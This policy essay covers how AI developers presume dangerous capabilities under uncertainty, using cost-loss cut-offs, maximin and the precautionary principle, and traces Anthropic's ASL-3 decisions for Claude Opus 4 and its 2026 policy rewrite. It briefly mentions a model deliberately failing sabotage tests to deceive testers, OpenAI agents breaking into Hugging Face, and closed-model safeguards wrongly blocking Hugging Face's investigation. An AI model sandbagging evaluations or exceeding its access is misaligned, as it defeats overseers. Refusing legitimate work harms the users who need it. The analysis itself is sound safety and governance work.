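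In 2025, Anthropic required informal forecasts of how much widely available elicitation techniques might improve and how the model would perform on the same tasks in the next round of testing. The company called both open research questions and hoped to make the forecasts reliable enough to use in judging risk.

Some questions need expert judgement because no practical test covers them, such as whether a novice who gets good advice would finish the laboratory work. In a structured exercise, each expert privately gives a low, a central and a high estimate, with reasons. The experts then see one another's answers and may revise their own. This makes it harder for one confident person to sway the group. But the experts rarely find out who was right, so it is hard to know whose estimates to trust.

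### From a score to a range

Suppose a developer tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory protocols. It decides in advance to clear only models that are plausibly no better than experts. It sets the expert level at 54 percent, the score OpenAI's gpt-oss study gives for an 80th-percentile expert on a test of this kind. The model answers 90 of 200 questions correctly, or 45 percent, which looks safely below the expert level.

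The developer first allows for chance. The standard error is √(0.45 × 0.55 / 200), or about 3.5 points, which gives a 90 percent interval of roughly 39 to 51 percent. The developer then adds four points for better elicitation and two for improvements expected before the next test.

| Estimate | Points added | Top of the range (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Measured score | | 45.0 |
| Allowance for chance | 5.8 | 50.8 |
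| Better elicitation | 4.0 | 54.8 |
| Improvements before the next test | 2.0 | 56.8 |

The full range is about 39 to 57 percent. Its top is above the 54 percent threshold, so the developer has not ruled the capability out and presumes that the model has it, even though the measured score is nine points below the threshold.

Suppose a colleague thinks better elicitation would add only two points and later improvements only one. The top of the range becomes 53.8 percent, and the developer clears the model. Both people have the same test results, and neither estimate is unreasonable.

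More testing might settle this disagreement. If the model still scored 45 percent on 800 questions, the allowance for chance would fall to 2.9 points, and even the more cautious estimate would be 53.9 percent, just below the line. But testing on more questions can't measure how much the score would rise with better elicitation. McFadyen and colleagues found an average gain of about 12 points on one benchmark when they gave models more computation. An allowance of that size would put this model well above the line again.

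### How much margin is enough, and who decides?

There is no agreed way to choose these allowances, or even a common unit for them. Anthropic's 2023 buffer was a sixfold margin in effective compute. *Responsible Scaling*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes a margin in risk, and tentatively suggests setting the threshold for one safety level at a hundredth of the risk that defines the next, before counting safeguards. If the upper threshold were a risk of 1 in 10,000 per year, the lower one would be 1 in a million. Nobody knows how to convert a margin in compute into a margin in risk, so it's impossible to say which of the two is more cautious.

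Those who want wide margins emphasise that dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) give this reason for adding safety margins to thresholds in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored the policies of 12 companies against standards drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The scores cover only written commitments, so a company may be more careful in practice than its policy requires.

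But a wide margin can also keep useful models from people who need them, especially when the choice is whether to publish the weights. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models, arguing that defenders need AI comparable to what attackers use. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* gives an example. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used open-weight models to help investigate a break-in by OpenAI agents because the safeguards on advanced closed models misclassified its work as an attack.

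For now, developers mostly decide for themselves what is plausible. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve subjective analysis. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, criticises the company for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate.

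Anthropic's July 2026 policy requires an outside review if a risk report covers a model that can automate AI research and leaves out information important for judging the risk. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can also request one. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish their disagreements, but they can't overrule the company. Anthropic thinks third parties should probably decide whether a developer's safety argument is good enough. Until they do, a company could at least publish its allowances before it sees the test results, so outsiders would know if it changed them to clear a model.

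## When is it right to act on the highest plausible capability?

Suppose a developer has estimated a range for its model's capability, and the top of the range is above the threshold. Whether to act on that top estimate depends on how likely it is to be right, how much harm the model would do without safeguards, and the benefits and drawbacks of the safeguards. Weather forecasters and doctors have a simple rule for such decisions.

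### The cut-off

Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, imagine someone who will lose an amount L if bad weather comes, unless they pay C beforehand for protection. If the probability of bad weather is p, doing nothing costs pL on average, so it makes sense to pay when pL is greater than C. If protection costs a tenth of the loss, the person should pay whenever the probability is above 10 percent.

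For an AI model, p is the probability that it has the dangerous capability. L is the expected loss if it does and the developer leaves it unguarded. C is the full cost of the safeguards, to users as well as to the company. Safeguards rarely prevent all of the harm, so let r be the share of the loss that they do prevent. The expected costs are then:

- without safeguards: pL
- with safeguards: C + p(1 − r)L

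The developer should protect the model when the second amount is smaller, which is when

p > C/(rL)

Doctors use a formula of the same form to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) explains that they divide the harm of the treatment by the product of the untreated disease's harm and the share of that harm the treatment prevents.

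L is much smaller than the damage from a successful attack because it is an average that includes cases where nobody who wants to build a weapon uses the capable model. If there is a 1 percent chance that someone would use the unguarded model in an attack costing $10 trillion, L is $100 billion.

Two invented cases use this value of L. In the first, the developer can install filters that cost $400 million and prevent 80 percent of the loss. The cut-off is 0.4/(0.8 × 100), or 0.5 percent, so the filters are worth their cost if the chance that the model is capable is more than 1 in 200.

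In the other case, the company considers a long pause that would cost $20 billion. Its rivals would soon release similar models, so the pause would prevent only 10 percent of the $100 billion loss. The cut-off is 20/(0.1 × 100), or 2, and since a probability can't be greater than 1, no probability justifies the pause. Even if the company were certain that the model was dangerous, it would spend $20 billion to prevent $10 billion of harm.

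If the rivals paused too, r might rise to 0.8, and the cut-off would be 75 percent even if the total cost tripled to $60 billion. An industry-wide pause could therefore make sense even when a pause by one company does not, if the companies were fairly sure of the danger.

The developer should also judge each safeguard by what it adds. Suppose stricter filters would cost another $2 billion and prevent a further 5 percent of the loss. Their cut-off is 2/5, or 40 percent, so if the probability of the capability is 10 percent, the developer should install the ordinary filters but not the stricter ones. A developer who acted as if the capability were certain would install both, so presuming capability can lead to overspending on the more expensive measures.

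People in other trades routinely act on small probabilities. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* collects estimates of C/L: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for deciding how much fuel to load on aircraft, and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. An orchard owner with a ratio of 0.02 should protect the crop when there is a 2 percent chance of damaging weather, even though the weather will usually turn out fine.

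The orchard owner pays for the protection and also owns the crop, but an AI company pays much of the cost of its safeguards while other people would suffer most of the harm from an attack. If the company in the first case expected to bear 1 percent of the loss, its private L would be $1 billion, and its private cut-off would be 50 percent instead of 0.5 percent. A company that considered only its own costs and losses would fail to safeguard many models that the public would want safeguarded.

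### What a reassuring test changes

Suppose the developer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its model is capable, and then runs a test. The test catches 80 percent of capable models and correctly clears 90 percent of incapable ones. Out of 1,000 models like this one, the results would be:

| | Test finds the capability | Test finds nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capable** | 240 | 60 | 300 |
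| **Not capable** | 70 | 630 | 700 |

The test finds nothing in 690 models, and 60 of those are capable. A negative result therefore lowers the probability that a model is capable from 30 percent to 8.7 percent. That is still far above the 0.5 percent cut-off for filters, so the developer should install them.

About nine in ten of these presumptions will be false alarms, since 630 of the 690 models lack the capability. The presumption is still right on these numbers. There are about ten incapable models for every capable one. Filters on those ten cost $4 billion, while filters on the capable model prevent an expected loss of $80 billion. A high rate of false alarms doesn't by itself show that a developer is being too cautious.

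To get below 0.5 percent, the developer would need a test that catches about 99 percent of capable models. It would miss 3 of the 300, and 3 out of 633 is just under 0.5 percent. Catching 95 percent would leave a probability of 2.3 percent, which is too high. It is hard to know whether any real test reaches 99 percent, because nobody has a large set of models known to be capable to try it on.

The developer could instead combine several imperfect tests. After two negative results from independent tests like the one above, the probability would be about 2.1 percent, and after three, just under 0.5 percent. But the tests have to miss capable models for different reasons. If all three use the same weak tools, they will tend to miss the same models, and the second and third results will add little. More tests also produce more false positives. With three, about 27 percent of incapable models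 would test positive at least once.

Sometimes a test isn't worth waiting for. Doctors face this problem too, and Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for the probability of disease in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). Below the lower threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the higher one, the doctor should treat without testing. Between them, the test is useful because its result could change the decision.

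With a cut-off of 0.5 percent, the 80 percent test could change the developer's decision only if the starting probability were between about 0.06 and 2.2 percent. At a starting probability of 30 percent, the developer should install the filters whatever the test finds, so there is no reason to wait for the result. A much better test might still allow the developer to remove the filters later.

### Harm that cannot be undone

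Richardson points out that the cost-loss rule assumes a decision-maker who cares only about average expense over the long run and can put a number on every consequence. This is reasonable for a road authority, which can make up for one bad decision over many winters, but much less reasonable for a pandemic, because a good long-run average doesn't help the people who die.

One response is to give catastrophic losses extra weight. If society counted each dollar of such a loss five times, the cut-off for filters would fall from 0.5 to 0.1 percent. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) recommends that regulators accept lower probabilities for more extreme harms, as aviation authorities do when they rate hazards by both severity and likelihood. The formula already lowers the cut-off for larger losses, because L is in the denominator, and the extra weight lowers it further.

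When a decision can't be reversed, waiting for evidence is also valuable. A developer can remove filters next month if it learns they were unnecessary, but it can't take back weights it has published.

Suppose that publishing a model's weights would bring benefits worth $2 billion, but there is a 1.5 percent chance that the model has a capability that would cause $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1.5 billion, so publishing now has an expected net benefit of $0.5 billion. Suppose also that a three-month trial would settle whether the model has the capability, and that the delay would reduce the benefits by $0.1 billion. If the developer waits, there is a 98.5 percent chance that the trial will clear the model and publication will bring $1.9 billion in benefits, which gives an expected benefit of about $1.87 billion. Publishing now is therefore better than never publishing, but waiting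 for the trial has more than three times the expected benefit of publishing now.

The calculation depends on the trial giving a clear answer. If the result were inconclusive, the developer would have lost three months and would face the same choice again. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein discusses US government guidance, in force until 2023, that told agencies they could defer a decision while they gathered data but warned that delay has costs too. He adds that agencies usually can't work out whether the delay is worthwhile, because they lack the information they would be waiting for.

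A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can presume the capability and release the model with filters while running the trial. In the first invented case, if the losses and costs are annual, three months of filters cost $100 million. At a probability of 8.7 percent, they prevent an expected loss of about $1.7 billion over those three months.

### Who should have to produce the evidence?

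The calculations so far take p as given, but the choice of default also affects how hard people try to find out whether the model is dangerous.

Developers are in the best position to find out what a model can do. They have the weights, training records, staff and computing power, while outside evaluators may get only a week with the model. Developers can also do more to ensure that a model's failure on a test is good evidence that it lacks the capability. If models count as safe until shown dangerous, a developer that does little testing will rarely find anything that obliges it to act.

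Suppose a perfect test becomes available for the model with an 8.7 percent chance of being capable, and filters cost the developer $400 million. If the developer must install filters until it shows that the model is safe, the test has a 91.3 percent chance of saving it $400 million, so the test is worth up to about $365 million to the company. If the developer needs no filters until someone shows that the model is dangerous, the test can't save it money and has an expected cost of about $35 million, because a positive result would require filters. The company may still test out of conscience, concern for its reputation or fear of lawsuits, but this default gives it a financial reason not to.

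This argument supports a presumption even when p is very uncertain, because the presumption gives developers a reason to reduce the uncertainty. However, it encourages them to look specifically for reassuring evidence. If regulators accepted a test that never finds anything, the company would save the full $400 million every time, more than it would save on average with a perfect test.

Someone other than the developer therefore has to judge whether the test was good enough. Clymer and colleagues want independent experts to write a "risk case", the strongest argument that a system is dangerous, for regulators to weigh against the developer's argument that it is safe. They took the idea from Charles Haddon-Cave, who proposed in his review of a British military aircraft crash that reviewers concentrate on finding possible failures.

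Under the burden-of-proof argument, a developer only has to bring the probability below the cut-off, and if it can't, the consequence may be filters rather than a ban. Critics object that the demand amounts to a ban because nobody knows how to prove an AI model safe, which would be true if developers had to prove that there was no risk at all. A more serious worry is that only careful companies will accept the burden, and that careless rivals will release similar models first. This lowers r in the formula, since one company's safeguards prevent less harm when people can get the same help elsewhere.

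### The average or the worst case

Some people doubt that anyone can estimate p. Economists speak of Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, when people know the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. A rule called maximin needs no probabilities. The decision-maker picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

Sunstein reports an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. With option A you either receive $100 or get shot, and with option B you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. Under maximin you choose B, which seems sensible if you know nothing about the odds. But if you knew that the chance of being shot was 1 in 10 million, you might well choose A.

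In both invented AI cases, the worst outcome is that the model turns out to be capable. With filters, this would cost $20.4 billion, counting the filters and the harm they fail to prevent, compared with $100 billion without them, so the maximin choice is to use the filters. With the pause, it would cost $110 billion, compared with $100 billion for carrying on, so the maximin choice is to carry on.

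For choices like these, using maximin is the same as setting p to 1 in the cut-off formula, so the developer should protect the model whenever C is less than rL. Maximin and expected-loss reasoning disagree when a measure would be worth its cost if the capability were certain, but the capability is too unlikely to justify it. If p were 0.1 percent, filters costing $400 million would prevent an expected loss of $80 million. A developer using maximin would install them, but one comparing expected losses would not.

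Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, argues that policymakers who face a meaningful but unquantified risk of catastrophe from AI should follow maximin, which means choosing the policy with the best worst case. Otherwise, they may wait for precise numbers until it is too late. He accepts that regulation could still be unjustified if it gave up benefits that probably outweigh the harm.

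Sunstein is more cautious. He starts from three conditions under which the philosopher John Rawls thought maximin made sense: people can't estimate the probabilities, they care little about what they would gain by taking the risk, and the worst outcome is one they could hardly accept. Gardiner adds that the threat must be credible. Sunstein doubts that the second condition holds in most real disputes. He argues that eliminating every worst case from AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. In another of his examples, regulators following maximin would ban a technology that might bring either net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million.

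Sunstein accepts maximin in some cases. He thinks regulators should ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by avoiding the worst case. They can often answer both questions roughly without knowing any probabilities. On this approach, it is reasonable to presume a capability when the result is a narrow filter on weapons-related biology, because most users would lose little. The case for a long pause is much weaker if the model would be widely useful.

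Gardiner's credibility condition has the same purpose as presuming only the highest *plausible* capability. But even credible threats can be too numerous to guard against. Sunstein imagines a society facing 10, 20 or 1,000 potentially catastrophic hazards of unknown probability. If each needed a $400 million safeguard, guarding against 1,000 would cost $400 billion. At some point, the society would have to decide which hazards were more likely.

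### Can precaution forbid every option?

The precautionary principle, the best-known version of the idea that people should act before the evidence is complete, has weak and strong forms. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials and activists wrote in 1998, goes further and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes a potentially harmful activity. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the principle in international law now extends to dangerous technologies, and could in theory require governments to regulate AI while scientists still disagree about the threat.

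Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, rejects the strong form of the principle because it "leads in no direction at all". Every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. Restricting a model might prevent an attack, but it might also slow vaccine development. A rule against any step that could cause serious harm would therefore forbid both releasing the model and restricting it.

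Sunstein thinks people overlook this problem because they look at only some of the risks. They dislike losses more than they value equal gains, and they notice dangers that come easily to mind. A terrorist using a chatbot is much easier to imagine than a patient who goes untreated because a filter blocked a researcher's question two years earlier.

This is a strong objection to any rule that counts the harm from release but not from restriction. But a developer using the cut-off formula has to count both, because C includes everything the safeguards cost. Suppose the filters in the first case slowed medical research enough to do $8 billion of harm. C would rise to $8.4 billion and the cut-off to 10.5 percent. The developer whose model has an 8.7 percent chance of being capable should then release it without those filters, or look for narrower ones.

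Sunstein's own position allows such a presumption. He accepts that spending money to prevent a small chance of disaster can be worthwhile, and compares this to buying smoke alarms and insurance. In *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle — and Managing Fear* (2012), he tries to rebuild the principle in a form that takes its supporters' concerns seriously, starting with catastrophic risks.

How much real false alarms cost is an empirical question. The argument here only requires developers to count those costs.

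### What if the numbers are guesses?

The $100 billion and the 30 percent in these examples are invented, and a real developer's figures would also be partly guesswork. Sunstein sees no basis for choosing between 10, 20, 40 and 60 percent as the chance that AI will cause horrific harm in the next 50 years. If L and p are guesses, the cut-off may look more precise than it is.

But a developer only needs to know whether p is above or below the cut-off, and rough figures are often enough for that. The table shows how much the figures in the first case can change before the decision changes.

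| Change to the first case | Cut-off | Install filters if p is 8.7 percent? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | Yes |
| L is $10 billion instead of $100 billion | 5% | Yes |
| Filters prevent 10 percent of the loss instead of 80 | 4% | Yes |
| Filters cost $4 billion instead of $400 million | 5% | Yes |
| L is $10 billion and filters prevent 40 percent of the loss | 10% | No |

If only L is wrong, the filters are still worthwhile unless L is less than about $5.7 billion, a seventeenth of the original guess. Sunstein recommends this kind of break-even analysis when people know a range but not the probabilities within it. For example, if a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, the government should go ahead.

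The method is less helpful when p might be on either side of the cut-off. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) raises a similar problem for people who want to take precautions for any AI system with a significant probability of being sentient. If they can't confidently say whether a system's probability of sentience is above or below their cut-off, they can't be confident they are applying the rule correctly.

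Mistakes close to the cut-off are fairly cheap, though. If the true probability is 0.6 percent, filters cost $400 million and prevent an expected loss of $480 million, so a developer who wrongly leaves them out loses $80 million on average. Mistakes are much more expensive when the estimate is wrong by a factor of 10 or 100. Errors that large are possible, especially in L, which depends on how many people want to cause mass harm and how often they would succeed.

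Estimates can also improve if people break the question into parts. Tokson makes this argument about extinction from AI, which is unprecedented but has components with some relevant history. Whether a particular model can coach a novice through laboratory work is a narrower question still, and testers can study it directly, even if they can't settle it within a month.

A developer can still choose numbers to fit the answer it wants. With L at $1 billion, the cut-off for filters is 50 percent, and with L at $10 trillion it is 0.005 percent. But an outsider can challenge a published number more easily than a statement that the risk is "acceptable".

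### When no evidence can rebut the presumption

An extremely low cut-off may also be impossible to meet through testing. If the developer sets L at $10 trillion, it has to bring the probability below 0.005 percent. Starting from 30 percent, it would need a test that catches about 99.99 percent of capable models. If no such test exists, the developer will keep presuming the capability whatever its testers find.

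A presumption that no test result can overturn does not distinguish models that barely failed the tests from models that came nowhere near passing, so policymakers learn nothing when a company announces such a presumption. It also undermines the burden-of-proof argument, because a developer has no reason to pay for better tests if the results cannot free it from the safeguards.

The results that would end the presumption should therefore be written down before testing begins. Such results are possible with the original cut-off of 0.5 percent. Suppose a smaller model has only a 1 percent chance of being capable, because it is well behind models that testers have already cleared. One negative result from the 80 percent test lowers that chance to about 0.2 percent, so the developer can clear the model. Three negative results from independent tests would be enough to clear the model that starts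 at 30 percent.

The developer should also record its actual estimate separately from the presumption, and be able to say which new evidence has changed the estimate and by how much.

When no affordable test could rule out a capability in a model, but the safeguards are still worth having, it is more honest to make them a standing requirement for all models of that type than to describe them as a response to uncertain test results. Hospitals and laboratories have had a similar requirement for decades.

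### Blood samples and new viruses

OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, requires health workers to follow "universal precautions", which means treating all human blood and certain other body fluids as if they were known to be infectious with HIV, hepatitis B and other bloodborne pathogens. Most samples are harmless, so nearly all of these precautions turn out to be unnecessary. But a worker can't tell by looking which samples are dangerous, and wearing gloves is a small burden compared with catching a serious disease.

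The rule also sensibly limits the presumption to what is plausible. Workers presume that the blood carries the pathogens it plausibly could, but they don't handle every sample as if it contained the deadliest known virus. Similarly, a developer might presume that a model could help a novice make a known weapon, but not that the model could invent a new one by itself.

Presuming a dangerous AI capability differs from treating every blood sample as infectious in how much the precautions interfere with useful work and how much control people keep over the hazard. Gloves don't make a blood test less accurate, but a filter on biology can make a model less useful to the researchers who need it. A hospital can therefore maintain a presumption that nobody ever rebuts more easily than an AI developer can. A blood sample also stays in the laboratory, whereas a model with published weights leaves its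 developer's control and can become more capable when someone builds a better scaffold.

Rules for new pathogens are a closer match, because officials expect to change them. In February 2020, when scientists knew little about the virus behind COVID-19, the World Health Organization (2020) issued interim safety guidance for laboratories testing patients' samples and promised to revise it as understanding improved. Laboratories could start testing before anyone had fully described the virus. But scientists around the world could study the virus, while the developer of a closed model controls who may study the model and for how long.

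### Fail-safe defaults

Computer security has a similar principle. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight principles for designing systems that control access to information. One of them, "fail-safe defaults", is that a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it. This is safer than allowing access unless a rule forbids it, because the designers of a large system will inevitably overlook some files, and allowing access by default would leave those files open to everyone.

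Saltzer and Schroeder's main argument for denying access by default is that ordinary use reveals wrongful refusals but not wrongful permissions. If an administrator forgets to give an employee permission to open a file, the employee complains and the administrator fixes the problem that afternoon. If the system instead allows access by default and the administrator forgets to forbid it, an outsider may read the file for years before anyone notices.

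Presuming capability resembles this default, because models that testers do not fully understand get stricter treatment. Saltzer and Schroeder also recognised that proving a negative is hard. To show that a system prevents all unauthorised use, they wrote, its designers must show that they have anticipated every possible threat. Testers face much the same problem in ruling out a dangerous capability.

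But false alarms about AI capability are harder to discover and correct. The locked-out employee knows she should have access, and the administrator can check. A biologist can also complain when a filter blocks her question, and the company may fix the filter, but her complaint doesn't show whether the model could help someone build a weapon. If the company was wrong to presume that it could, the mistake may last as long as the model does unless someone keeps testing. The case for strict defaults in computer security depends partly on how quickly people discover wrongful refusals, so it doesn't fully apply to AI capability.

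Saltzer and Schroeder treated their principles as warnings, not absolute rules. A designer who departed from one should review that part of the system carefully and either deal with the trouble or show that it was unimportant. A developer that wants to release an undetermined model without safeguards could meet the same standard by publishing its estimates of p, L, r and C and explaining why the probability is below the cut-off.

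## What happened when Anthropic could not rule a capability out?

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under protections that it was not sure the model needed. Its testers had not established whether the model could help a novice build a biological weapon, and the company's policy required the protections when such a capability could not be ruled out. This rule became harder to apply as models improved, and in February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy without it.

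### The rule in force in 2025

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2, the baseline for all its models before Opus 4, includes training a model to refuse dangerous requests and defending the weights against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 is meant to withstand sophisticated attackers who don't work for a government. Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, and hoped to fill in the details once it knew more about what models at those levels could do.

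Anthropic added the presumption of capability to its policy in October 2024. The first version had relied on tests chosen in advance, which could miss new dangers or trigger too early. The new version instead required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. Under this rule, models needed stricter safeguards if they reached the thresholds or, as Anthropic put it when it released Opus 4, "if we have not yet determined that they are sufficiently far below them".

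Version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect on May 14, 2025, shortly before the release, let Anthropic deploy a model in two cases. In the first, the model was far enough below the thresholds for ASL-2 to apply. In the second, the model had passed a threshold, and Anthropic had put ASL-3 in place and confirmed that the model needed nothing stricter. If Anthropic could not rule out that a model had passed a threshold, the model did not meet the first condition, so in practice the company had to handle it under the second.

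The same version also narrowed ASL-3, which no longer required Anthropic's security to stop sophisticated insiders, meaning employees capable of stealing the weights. Relaxing a standard just before having to meet it invites suspicion, but the stated reason makes sense for biological weapons. The danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and a jailbreak that spreads online is more likely to lead to that than a theft by one employee.

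### The weapons-planning trial

The most direct evidence about Opus 4 came from an uplift trial reported in Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025). People without significant expertise in the subject had up to two days to write a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other groups could also use one of the two new models with its safeguards removed. Each group had eight to ten people, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans for accuracy and completeness.

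| Group | Average score (%) | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25 ± 13 | |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42 ± 11 | 1.7 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63 ± 13 | 2.5 |

Anthropic expected the added risk to be acceptable at a ratio of 2.8 or less and significant at 5 or more. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but Anthropic decided it was too close to that threshold to rule the capability out, even though the plans written with the model still contained critical errors. A developer that presumed safety would have treated the same result as a pass.

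The trial could hardly have confirmed the capability. The control group scored 25 percent, so even perfect plans would have given a ratio of only 4, which is below the upper threshold. The scores are also only a loose measure of the danger. A plan that earns 63 percent of the marks is not 2.5 times as likely to produce a weapon as one that earns 25 percent, because a single bad mistake can ruin an otherwise good plan. No one in the trial did any laboratory work. Each group was also so small that a couple of unusually strong or weak plans could have moved the averages a good deal.

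The other tests didn't settle whether the model had the capability either. Biologists questioned the model directly. It answered questions about weapons and worked through long virology tasks, some involving images. Testers also asked models to design DNA fragments that would assemble into a pathogen's genetic material and get past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. The models could do one or the other, but none could reliably do both for all ten pathogens in the test.

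Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day as the larger model, stayed under ASL-2. Its ratio of 1.7 was much further below 2.8 than the larger model's, and this is what the policy meant by "sufficiently far". People using Sonnet 4 still scored higher than the control group, so Anthropic was not treating every sign of uplift as a reason for ASL-3.

### What the presumption brought with it

When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model before Opus 4, it concluded that ASL-2 was enough but warned that its next models might need more. For Opus 4, it said it had not determined whether the model required ASL-3. It did rule out the need for anything stricter, so it presumed a need for only one level above ASL-2.

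The new deployment measures targeted a narrow class of material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Classifiers, which are separate AI systems, scanned users' questions and the model's answers in real time and blocked this material. Anthropic aimed them at extended help with a weapons project and at universal jailbreaks, which defeat the safeguards across many questions. It did not try to block single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for sarin. The company also paid outsiders to find jailbreaks and monitored use for signs of them.

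ASL-3 involved more than 100 security controls. In one of them, Anthropic limited how fast data could leave the systems that held a model's weights. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them and would be more likely to be caught.

Anthropic also said that if it later found Opus 4 was below the threshold, it "may remove or adjust" the protections. It did not promise to lift them or set a deadline for deciding. It has since supported a long laboratory trial with human participants, but called the results ambiguous and said that such studies take so long that more powerful models are out before they finish. A precaution Anthropic took because it could not determine one model's capability has, in effect, become a standing requirement. ASL-3 is still in place, and in the July 2026 policy Anthropic plans to maintain or improve those protections for any model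 that could significantly help people with basic technical training build a weapon of this kind.

### Ruling out the next thresholds

Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4 was clearly below the thresholds above ASL-3, but its successors were less clear cases. In March 2025, the company had defined the CBRN-4 threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme, and the AI R&D-4 threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic concluded that neither Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, nor Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had crossed either threshold.

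By then the automated tests were no longer much help in ruling out the capability to do AI research. They consisted of coding and research tasks that Anthropic had chosen as early signs of that capability, and the models were passing most of them. One task was to make a piece of low-level code run faster, with a threshold of a 300-fold speedup, which Anthropic equated with 40 hours of expert work. Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup with an experimental scaffold but less than half that with the company's standard one, so the elicitation gap was large even for testers who knew the model well.

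These tests had been useful because failing them was evidence that a model could not replace a researcher. The new models passed, but passing didn't show that they could replace one, so Anthropic asked its staff whether they could.

For Opus 4.5, Anthropic surveyed 18 employees, mostly among the heaviest internal users of its coding tool. None thought the model could completely automate a junior researcher's job, although two said, with caveats, that it was close to replacing a junior researcher. Respondents' median estimate was that the model made them 100 percent more productive. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic surveyed 16 people and based its finding on AI research mainly on their answers. None believed that three months of better scaffolding and tools could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher.

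Some respondents' first answers suggested that the model had the capability. Anthropic followed up and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Clearing up misunderstandings is reasonable, but if testers question only the worrying answers, the follow-up can only make the result more reassuring, because nobody checks whether a "no" also came from a misunderstanding.

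A staff survey has other weaknesses as evidence for ruling out a capability. Even if the 16 respondents had been a random sample, a unanimous "no" would be consistent with about 17 percent of the staff disagreeing. They were not a random sample, and their company would face new obligations if they said yes. They also knew the model only through existing tools, while the question was partly about tools that don't exist yet. But they had spent weeks giving the model real research work, and no benchmark captures that experience. The survey is decent evidence of what the model could do at the time, but much weaker as an upper bound on its capability.

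The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), thought Anthropic was right to release the model under ASL-3 but that its process was "breaking down" and might not get the right answer for the next model. He particularly doubted the sabotage tests. Anthropic had not managed to elicit the model's full ability on one of them, and a model that wanted to deceive its testers would have a reason to fail.

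On February 10, 2026, Anthropic conceded that confidently ruling out AI R&D-4 was becoming increasingly difficult and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. It had already decided not to rely on those assessments alone. If Opus 4.6 had crossed that threshold, Anthropic's policy would have required a written case explaining the risks from a misaligned model and how the company had dealt with them. Anthropic published a sabotage risk report that served a similar purpose, but maintained that the model had not crossed the threshold.

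Anthropic took an odd halfway position, formally judging the model to be "below" the threshold but meeting part of the obligation anyway. Under the rule as written, a model whose capability Anthropic could barely rule out was not obviously "sufficiently far below" the threshold.

### The February 2026 rewrite

Two weeks later, on February 24, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. It gave three reasons, the first of which was the "zone of ambiguity". Anthropic had hoped to show other companies and governments clear evidence when a model crossed a threshold, and the ambiguity had left it without that evidence.

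The second reason was that governments had moved slowly and the political mood had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. The third was that one company might not be able to build the safeguards for higher levels. Anthropic cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, which said that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 so loosely that it was sure to comply, but it thought this would betray the purpose of the policy.

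According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic had previously committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.0 replaced that commitment with a list of plans for each threshold. Anthropic now promises to delay development only in certain situations, for example if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. A clarification in April added that the company remains free to pause at other times.

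Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly available models and some internal ones. Each report weighs the models' capabilities together with the safeguards, the likely attackers and the benefits. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report if Anthropic thinks AI systems like its own are creating a high level of risk across the industry and wants to continue partly because competitors would create that risk anyway.

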